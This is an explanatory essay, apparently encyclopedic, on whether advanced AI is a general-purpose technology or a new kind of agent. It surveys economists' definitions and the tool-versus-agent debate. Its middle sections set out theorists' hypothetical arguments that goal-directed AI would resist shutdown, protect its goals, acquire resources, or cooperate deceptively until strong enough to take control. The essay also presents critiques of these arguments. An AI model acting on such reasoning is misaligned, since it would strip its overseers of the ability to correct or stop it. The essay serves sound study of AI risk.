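# Is advanced AI a general-purpose technology or a new kind of agent?

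## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract or finding a bug in a program. Its best-known products are language models, which are neural networks (very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers) trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made them familiar to the public. Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

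Writers disagree about what sort of thing advanced AI is. Some class it with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Others expect AI to become a new kind of agent, something that acts in the world to achieve goals, or believe it already is one. The answer matters for policy. If AI is a technology, the main worries are who uses it, for what, and how fast firms and workers can adjust. If it is an agent, it might do things that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Much of the disagreement, however, comes from loose wording, because "agent" and "just a technology" each have several meanings in this literature.

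### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in a 1995 paper. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates that paper's three characteristics. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

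Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that electric motors supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry in 1894, and that adoption levelled off around 1929. All the sectors they examine adopted electricity at about the same time, whereas computers later spread quickly through some industries and slowly through others.

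Electric power took decades to improve. At first it replaced gas lighting and drove small motors and streetcars. Around 1900, textile mills often just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same central shaft. Later, manufacturers fitted a separate motor to each machine, which led to further inventions. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that under steam, the machines that drew the most power had to stand near the shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order in which the work passed through them. This change, together with new tools for cutting hardened steel, made Ford's assembly line possible. Washing machines, refrigerators and eventually computers also depended on electric power.

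Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the marks of a general-purpose technology to some extent, so the difference is one of degree. Bekar and colleagues add the condition that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen. They also point out that a technology can become general-purpose without any clear date, as with the electronic computer, which plainly did not qualify in 1950 but plainly did by 1990.

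A more serious disagreement concerns growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau include a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in their definition of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave it out, citing the laser as a counterexample. Astronomers, shopkeepers and surgeons all use lasers, but the technology fitted into existing ways of working and caused no general upheaval. On their definition, AI could qualify without ever producing a surge in measured productivity.

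### Three senses of "agent"

The other term, "agent", has a less settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition in AI research and note that computer scientists have used the word in disparate ways since the 1970s. Three of its senses matter here, and a shopping trip can show how they differ.

Suppose a family asks a language model what to buy for a week of dinners. The model writes a shopping list, and somebody does the shopping. This is tool AI, a system that supplies answers or plans and leaves people to act on them.

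**An agent that acts over many steps.** Now the family lets the same model use a web browser. It opens a grocer's site, searches for onions, puts them in the basket, works down the list and pays. That makes it a multi-step agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward an assigned task, using software tools, without approval at each step. OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025, and the legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists ordering groceries among its uses. Kolt draws his main distinction here, between AI systems that are tools and those that are "actors".

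Most industry definitions also belong here. Lassiter and Bent report OpenAI's definition as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gathers others, several of which depend on whether a language model's output controls what the surrounding program does next. These definitions describe how a system is engineered. The survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) warns that an AI agent is not equivalent to a philosopher's agent; the AI agent need only perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act on them.

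In one sense, an agent is a **goal-directed** system, which means it changes its behaviour when circumstances change so as still to reach the same outcome. For example, if a model is ordering food and the grocer's site is closed, it finds another shop, whereas a recorded series of clicks would fail. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses "agent" in roughly this sense, but claims only that such systems behave as if they had beliefs and goals, whatever may or may not be going on inside them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same "as if" qualification. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven leading definitions of agency and finds some form of goal-directed behaviour in every one.

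Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A chess program adapts to any move its opponent makes but to nothing outside the game. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* suggests that the more varied the settings a system can adapt to, the stronger the case for calling it an agent. A model that finds one shop closed and tries the next is therefore only weak evidence, because it may be reproducing a familiar pattern from the many written accounts of people doing the same. Better evidence would come from seeing it adapt to many different obstacles, some of them unfamiliar, which is the idea behind formal tests of goal-directedness.

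An AI system is **an agent with goals of its own** if it pursues ends that no user or developer gave it. For example, it might shop for groceries online when nobody has asked for food or placed a standing order, and no developer has instructed it to keep the cupboard full. A system that shops every Friday because someone set a timer does not meet this condition. Neither does a system that looks for a second grocer without being asked, if it does so to provide a dinner the family requested.

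*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses the term "agent-for" for the ordinary commercial case, in which a system acts for a purpose that is external to it and meaningful to somebody else. By contrast, an older computer science definition by Franklin and Graesser (1996) requires an agent to pursue its own agenda. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which an autonomous agent must generate its own norms or goals and be the product of its own activity. On this account, language models meet neither condition.

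The strictness of the test matters in practice. Suppose training accidentally left the shopping system with a tendency to hoard tinned fish, and it keeps ordering more whatever the family says. No user or developer gave it that goal. Barandiaran's test would still not count the system as an agent, because the tendency came from the training process rather than from the system itself. The family loses money either way, so the looser test is the relevant one for questions of control.

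Working for somebody else also doesn't rule out having goals of one's own, since employees do both. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose information and interests may differ. Kolt's article applies the economic theory of this problem to AI agents.

### How a text predictor comes to act

In the first stage of training, a language model is trained only to predict text. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in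 a hundred. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model continues a text much as human writers would have.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model at this stage is not goal-directed. The penalty measures only how well the model's probabilities fit the text, so training gives it no preference about outcomes. The paper's simpler example is a classifier, which sorts items into classes. A classifier has no preference among the answers if its training scores only the accuracy of its probabilities, but it gains one if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another, because something other than the evidence then pulls it toward that class. The argument is based on what the words mean rather than on measurements of an actual model, but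 it does show that the place to look for goals is in whatever developers add after training it to predict.

Developers usually add two more stages of training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of requests followed by good responses, so that a model that might have continued a question with more questions learns to answer it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, people or an automatic check score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that these stages typically make a language model goal-directed, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* adds that reinforcement learning can enable agents built on language models to pursue goals over longer periods. For example, developers could run the shopping model through thousands of practice errands, with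 some of the shops closed, and reward the runs in which the right goods arrived, however the model got them.

A language model by itself only turns text (or images) into more text. Engineers call the ordinary computer program around it scaffolding, and Kolt sorts what the scaffolding provides into planning, memory and tool use. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and the format for calling each one. The model might respond with a request to search the grocer's site for onions. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends the longer text back. The model then produces another request, perhaps to put the cheapest bag in the basket. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit set by the developer. The same loop can operate a browser, with the program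 sending pictures of the screen and the model returning clicks and keystrokes.

In the basic arrangement, the model retains nothing between turns of the loop. Its only record of having bought the onions is the text the program feeds back and any notes in an outside database. For longer jobs, the scaffolding can also prompt the model to break the task into smaller ones before it starts.

AutoGPT, an early example released in March 2023, shows how little the loop itself requires. The program ran on GPT-4, which people were already using as a chatbot. Users could instruct it to order takeaway food, build a website or start further agents to help with the work. Kolt adds that it was not especially reliable and needed the user's consent for certain actions. The ability to act over many steps thus comes from the model and the program together, and without the program the same network is just a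 chatbot. Goal-directedness depends much more on the network. If a shop is closed, for example, the scaffolding passes that information to the model, but the model's training largely determines how it responds.

### What "just a technology" can mean

People who call AI "just a technology" may be making a claim about its origin, about its economic role or about its behaviour.

The claim about origin, that people built advanced AI, is true but doesn't settle whether it is an agent. People also built Operator, which is an agent in at least the engineers' sense, and if someone one day builds a system with goals of its own, that system will have human builders too.

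The economic claim is that AI does for the economy what electricity did. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three conditions for a general-purpose technology because it has applications in nearly every sector, improves as computing power, algorithms and data grow, and enables further innovations in fields from medicine to transport. Economists can check this claim against adoption surveys, prices and patents.

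The claim about behaviour is that AI has no goals of its own. Evidence for or against it must come from what systems do when their instructions don't cover a situation or when circumstances change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, make an economic claim that its effects will spread over decades and a claim about control that AI is a tool people can control. These two claims need separate support.

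The three marks economists use to identify a general-purpose technology don't concern how it behaves. So even if AI resembles electricity in those respects, it doesn't follow that AI also lacks goals. Technologies in the class differ widely in other ways. Bekar and colleagues include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship alongside electricity because of how each relates to the rest of the economy.

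The same three economists' 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*, counts the domestication of animals among history's general-purpose technologies. The American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*, from an exhibition on the horse, describes how nineteenth-century businessmen weighed the cost of a horse's feed, shelter and veterinary care against the freight it moved or the grain it milled, and judged it a better bargain than steam for some tasks. By the 1870s the United States had issued more than 300 patents for horse-powered machinery, including a ferry whose paddle wheels were driven by a horse on a treadmill. Horses also wanted food and rest, goals that no owner had given them, and a carter who forgot this could lose his load. They show that something can serve as productive equipment across an economy and also be an agent in the fullest sense, though they are not evidence about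 what goes on in language models.

The opposite inference also fails. A chess program pursues goals within its game, but most industries have no use for it, so being an agent does not make a system a general-purpose technology. An agent can still be one, though. If the shopping system spread to most homes and firms, grew cheaper and better every year, and led grocers to redesign their warehouses around it, it would have all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's marks. An economist could establish that from sales figures and patent records without learning whether the system ever shopped without being asked.

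## What theorists predicted before language models

Years before ChatGPT was released, writers were arguing over whether advanced AI would be an agent. They had few relevant systems to observe, so they reasoned from what it means to have a goal, from how programmers wrote software at the time, and from what customers would pay for. Their forecasts differ largely because they began with different assumptions.

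### The chess robot

In the best-known early argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (Omohundro 2008, *The Basic AI Drives*). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a conference talk in March 2008, he said that unless its designers took great care, the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

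Omohundro began his argument by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether engineers had built the system from neural networks or hand-written rules. He also assumed that the system could predict the effects of its actions, including actions that change the system itself.

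Suppose the robot values only playing games, at one point each, and will play 1,000 more if nobody stops it. If there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, its expected score is 500. Disabling the switch raises that to 1,000. Even an action that lowers the chance of shutdown by one percentage point adds ten points. Nothing in the robot's scoring counts against these actions, so it takes them, even without a fear of death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, although members of his audiences had stood up "red in the face" to dispute it.

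The other drives follow in the same way. A faster algorithm improves every later game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. It also has reason to acquire energy, matter and computing time, because they allow more chess and its scoring ignores who had them before. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, argues that the robot has reason to protect its goal as well. If someone altered it to also play checkers, it would play less chess. Its present scoring counts that as a loss, so it would resist the change.

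The argument applies to proving theorems or buying groceries as much as to chess, provided the goal takes time and resources. The claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

There are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro himself discussed a chess robot whose designers define its goal as a high number in the register that counts its wins. Such a robot can increase the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

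Omohundro had to explain why systems with muddled or conflicting goals would end up behaving like the single-minded robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without becoming better off. Omohundro relied on a result from economics that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of one consistent score, called a utility function. He predicted that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find such inconsistencies and remove them. That may be true, but his claim about systems "of any design" then depends on whether they have this ability and whether the repair is worth the resources it takes.

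Ordinary chess programs do none of this, because their calculations cover only the game. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a sceptical blog post from Utrecht University, interpreted Omohundro as talking about "AIs of the kind we already have". Omohundro's talk covered every system discussed at the conference, but only once learning and self-improvement had made the system powerful. The system did not have to be more intelligent than people.

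The philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on systems far more intelligent than people. His 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* defended two claims. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about anything people care about. The other is instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that some means would help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that this is dangerous because a superintelligent agent with a reason to take control of resources might succeed, while a weak one couldn't do much about it.

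### How much the argument proves

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that Bostrom's inference moves too fast. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

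Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The chess robot lacks restraint because Omohundro gave it only one value. If its scoring also subtracted 50 points for deceiving its owner, a deception would still be worthwhile if it gained 500 games, but not if it gained ten. The outcome therefore depends on how much weight the system gives its other values and how much it stands to gain.

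Some writers argue that training will get these weights wrong. They cite an agent that developers rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will grow into catastrophe. A system is misaligned if its goals are not quite the ones people would want it to have, so one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless.

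He also argues that these accidents involve very simple systems, and that language models understand much more of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act after long training toward a goal, because the model was only describing what it would do.

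Other researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which defines the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and V\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. A position is therefore powerful if the agent could do well from it whatever it turned out to value. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of reassigning rewards among states, positions with more options give more power.

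Being switched off leaves an agent with no options. Suppose a very patient agent can choose among five states, including "off", and stay in its choice forever. If each state gets a different reward at random, "off" has a one-in-five chance of getting the highest. Otherwise, the agent does best by staying on.

Thorstad makes three objections. First, power in this sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use it to save the whales. Second, counting states gives odd results. If designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, the same counting implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either designers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Third, developers don't assign values at random. Thorstad values helping an old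 lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is easy on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with the swapped values.

Defenders of the argument can reply that catastrophe doesn't require a hostile or power-hungry agent. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources among the regions of a universe. The agent will drain any region it is indifferent to if the resources yield more elsewhere, so indifference to people would be enough for catastrophe. Thorstad answers that his opponents must argue for that indifference, since existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements. But he also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and a system might understand morality without being motivated by it.

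They could also say he asks for too much. The version he sets out to rebut, Joe Carlsmith's, requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. If one very capable system could do the damage, a rare defect might be enough, although defenders would then have to show that other systems and people couldn't contain that system.

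Thorstad's criticism succeeds against the view that catastrophe follows merely from having goals. It does not refute Goal Realization, and it makes the other claims depend on what a system learns in training. Whether AI is a new kind of agent depends on the middle claim, Goal Pursuit. A system that sometimes blocked its own shutdown to finish a job would behave in a way that electricity never does, even if it did not try to control the world.

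### Karnofsky's map software

All of this assumes that advanced AI will have goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that nobody had properly argued for this. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that hoped to build AI with safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. He noted that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as having "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", which puts the disputed premise into the definition.

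Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick anybody. He expected more intelligent software to work the same way. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

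Karnofsky disagreed with people who expected AI to reach high intelligence by rewriting itself and so become an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and come out as a better tool. To those who worried that a tool would do dangerous things to gather data, he replied that it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more. He accepted that somebody might build an agent in a race for power, but he thought this called for security measures, since anyone reckless enough to do it was unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals.

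Some of this came from Karnofsky's exchange the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn argued that a system which only answers questions is unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. His example was a master program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to one's car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Tallinn's master program closely resembles the scaffolding around today's language models.

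Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the same call. He thought it most likely that the Singularity Institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. A 2023 discussion thread, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, sums up his reply as saying that tool AI is nontrivial and not obviously how developers should or will build AGI.

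Karnofsky had sketched a program that tries every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky first argued that this calculation would be too difficult. Even map software can't check every route and has to use shortcuts, and open-ended problems are far harder. It took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position within 20. Yudkowsky argued that a planner that beat people at problems of this kind would have to do original research. It would then resemble an agent internally, and its builders would face many of the same safety problems.

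Displaying the answer is also harder than it sounds. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, its users might have to trust it. Rewarding the tool for accurate predictions creates another problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

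Yudkowsky illustrated what developers would naturally build with software that acts without asking anyone, such as stability control in cars, factory robots that move parts, and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. He suggested that people notice programs that give advice because those are the ones they deal with. He allowed that a pure planner might be the best design, but disagreed that the safety problems go away if the AI doesn't carry out its own plans.

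Bostrom made a related point in passages of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that is good enough at solving problems must plan its own search for a solution, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. That plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt the search. If the software carries out the plan, it has acted before anyone sees an answer. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool may be the most effective resource its owner has, so its best advice might be to let it act.

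### Gwern's case that agents win

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in 2016 that agents would replace tools even if tools were safer. The economic part of the argument is that human review limits how much a faster AI can speed up decisions. If review takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and a better AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*), which is Amdahl's law. When review takes half the time, an AI that is ten times faster speeds up the process by about 1.8 times, and no AI can more than double its speed. In high-frequency trading, a firm that has a person review each trade will lose to one that doesn't.

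People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the human players mostly picked among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Customers also want outcomes, and a driver who asks for directions would often rather just be at the destination. Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure for it to continue.

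The other part of the argument says that the ability to choose actions makes a system more intelligent, at several levels:

- **Computation.** A network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, as the mechanism called attention allows, and can spend longer on hard problems.
- **Training and design.** A program can choose which examples to learn from, how large an adjustment to make after each error, and even how to arrange the network.
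- **Data.** Imagine a program that must find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Tests at random temperatures would have to number roughly a thousand. If the program always tests halfway between the hottest sample that held and the coolest that cracked, it needs about ten.
- **Experiments.** A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of random movements contains little to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess and then improves on it can make progress. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself.

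Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to give only answers, so it should do as well as a tool where acting is useless and better where acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn which situation it is in. It doesn't show that developers can train such an agent at an acceptable cost.

The list also uses the word "action" loosely. It includes cases where a network attends more closely to one word than another, which changes nothing outside the network and happens in every chatbot answer. A system that only gives advice could get most of these gains. Even in the experiments, AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. A model might also learn most of what it knows from a fixed collection of text, and developers might add the ability to act afterwards. In that case, acting would contribute little to its intelligence.

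The economic argument is stronger, but it is a reason to expect multi-step agents that do what their owners ask. Removing the human reviewer to save time does not give a firm's software goals of its own. The "want" in Gwern's title refers to pressure from markets and engineering.

Gwern also questioned Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Google earns money when people use its maps, and Gwern assumed that it constantly tests changes on users to increase that use. Drivers follow the directions, which changes road traffic, and Google receives data about the change. On this view, Google Maps and this testing together behave like an agent seeking user traffic and advertising revenue, though nobody designed them as one.

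### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that studies of superintelligence usually modeled AI as a mind with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do. Developers build them through research and development, and the systems perform tasks, which Drexler called services.

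A service does a particular job with limited time and resources, then delivers a result. When engineers design a bridge, one service might propose structures, another might calculate the loads, and a third might check the first two for errors, while the engineers decide what to build. Enough of these services could together do any task people wanted done, including developing new services. The collection as a whole would then have general capability, and no single system in it would need a lasting goal. AI could also speed up its own improvement without any program rewriting itself as Omohundro had imagined, because the improvement would happen across many laboratories and tools.

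Drexler's proposal answers part of Gwern's economic argument, since a narrow service can still act quickly and without human review. It is less clear why customers would always prefer a collection of services to one system that handles the whole job. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the economy contains too many changing tasks for special-purpose software to cover, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler replied that services can also develop new services. He did not think his proposal ruled out dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler wrote that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated".

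### What would have counted against each prediction

These authors made claims of different breadth, so the same observation can count against one of them and leave another untouched.

| Author | Which AI the prediction concerned | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Any advanced AI that has goals and can foresee what happens to itself | Capable goal-directed systems regularly ignore easy ways to avoid shutdown or gain resources, although nobody trained them to |
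| Bostrom | Superintelligent AI, for the forecast of catastrophe | Superintelligent systems with many different goals accept correction without any special design |
| Karnofsky | AGI in general | Developers can't separate planning from acting, or systems that only give advice deliberately mislead their users |
| Yudkowsky | Planners more intelligent than people | Developers build such a planner, and it understands requests and explains its plans reliably, without special work on safety |
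| Gwern | AI in competitive use, more so as it improves | Systems that only advise match agents on hard tasks, and firms free to drop human review keep it |
| Drexler | Advanced AI up to superintelligent level | Single general systems with lasting goals displace collections of bounded services |

Omohundro's proviso makes his prediction hard to test. If a system lets its owner switch it off, he can say that its developers counteracted the drive, and companies do train their models to behave well. A fair test would have to compare systems with and without that training. Bostrom's forecast is even harder to check in advance. He warned in *Superintelligence* that a system with bad goals might cooperate while it was weak, because cooperation would serve those goals until the system was strong enough not to need it. Good behaviour from today's systems therefore can't refute his forecast.

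## The case that AI is a technology people use

People who call AI a tool often treat three arguments as one. The first is that AI will spread slowly and people can keep control of it. The second is that language models are a means of using what other people have written. The third depends on defining an agent as something that originates its own goals. Any one of these arguments could be true even if the other two were false.

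### The normal technology thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to argue against treating it as something like a separate species, as both hopeful and fearful forecasts often do. The word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

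The thesis combines a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool and not a humanlike intelligence. The prediction is that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades. Proponents of the thesis offer this as the median outcome but don't put a probability on it. The prescription is that people should stay in control of AI, which they believe requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. Someone could reject the description and still accept the prescription, since an AI with its own goals would give people even more reason to stay in control.

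The prediction depends on separating four stages that people often lump together as "progress in AI". The first is invention, when researchers develop a new method, such as the language model. Narayanan and Kapoor call the second stage innovation, when a company turns the method into a product, such as one that flags risky clauses in contracts. Adoption happens when a law firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through the profession, as firms change how they train juniors and bill clients. Invention can move very fast without speeding up the later stages.

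Products take longer to develop when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let an unproven car drive everywhere. Some knowledge is also hard to collect. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and researchers have to test new drugs on people.

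Standard tests of AI hide these delays. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised law. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, so there is no answer key to grade it against. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that tasks that are easier to test are less like the work that defines a profession.

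Organisations then have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's benefits were still missing from the productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. They dispute claims that people have taken up AI unusually fast, because those claims ignore how many hours people use it. In June 2026 they extended the argument to software engineers.

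*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early impacts would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat the resemblance as an assumption to keep until specific evidence counts against it. They also exclude military AI and decline to predict anything beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but people still control it.

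### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody on the Manhattan Project could have missed a successful explosion, and the weapon soon changed world politics. They argue that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious and would not have such immediate effects. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, no business, government or safety team would have reason to change its plans.

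They find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether they can do so depends on laws and institutions as much as on the systems themselves. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands the world, are very hard to apply. Definitions based on exam scores are easy to apply, but a system can meet them without being much use at work.

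Some commentators called o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a kind of AGI. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of the same design, which would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program. Such a system might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs.

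They concede that AI might one day speed up research on AI methods without limit, which could make some effects sudden, and they want early warning systems for that. They consider such a speedup separate from AGI, since either could come without the other.

This argument is stronger for AI's economic effects than for its dangers. *AI as Normal Technology* itself lists sudden increases in offensive capability, such as new help for bioterrorists, among the shocks that societies should prepare for. A particular capability can therefore matter as soon as it arrives, even if "AGI" is a poor name for it.

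### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for control by distinguishing a system's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They regard capability as a property of the system, but power as dependent on what people connect it to. A model that can write a perfect payment order still can't move money if nobody has given it access to an account. *AGI is not a milestone* criticizes Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" for mixing the two, since it includes proving theorems and writing novels but also ordering materials and directing experiments.

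Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. An AI system gains power as it becomes more capable, and then it uses that power against people. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that people can limit the power AI systems get, and that alignment is too unreliable to be the main defence.

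They are optimistic partly because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who use AI. They regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. When real work needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and keep people in charge of the whole. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters to the rest of their case because an AI that could talk its overseers into anything would be much harder to control.

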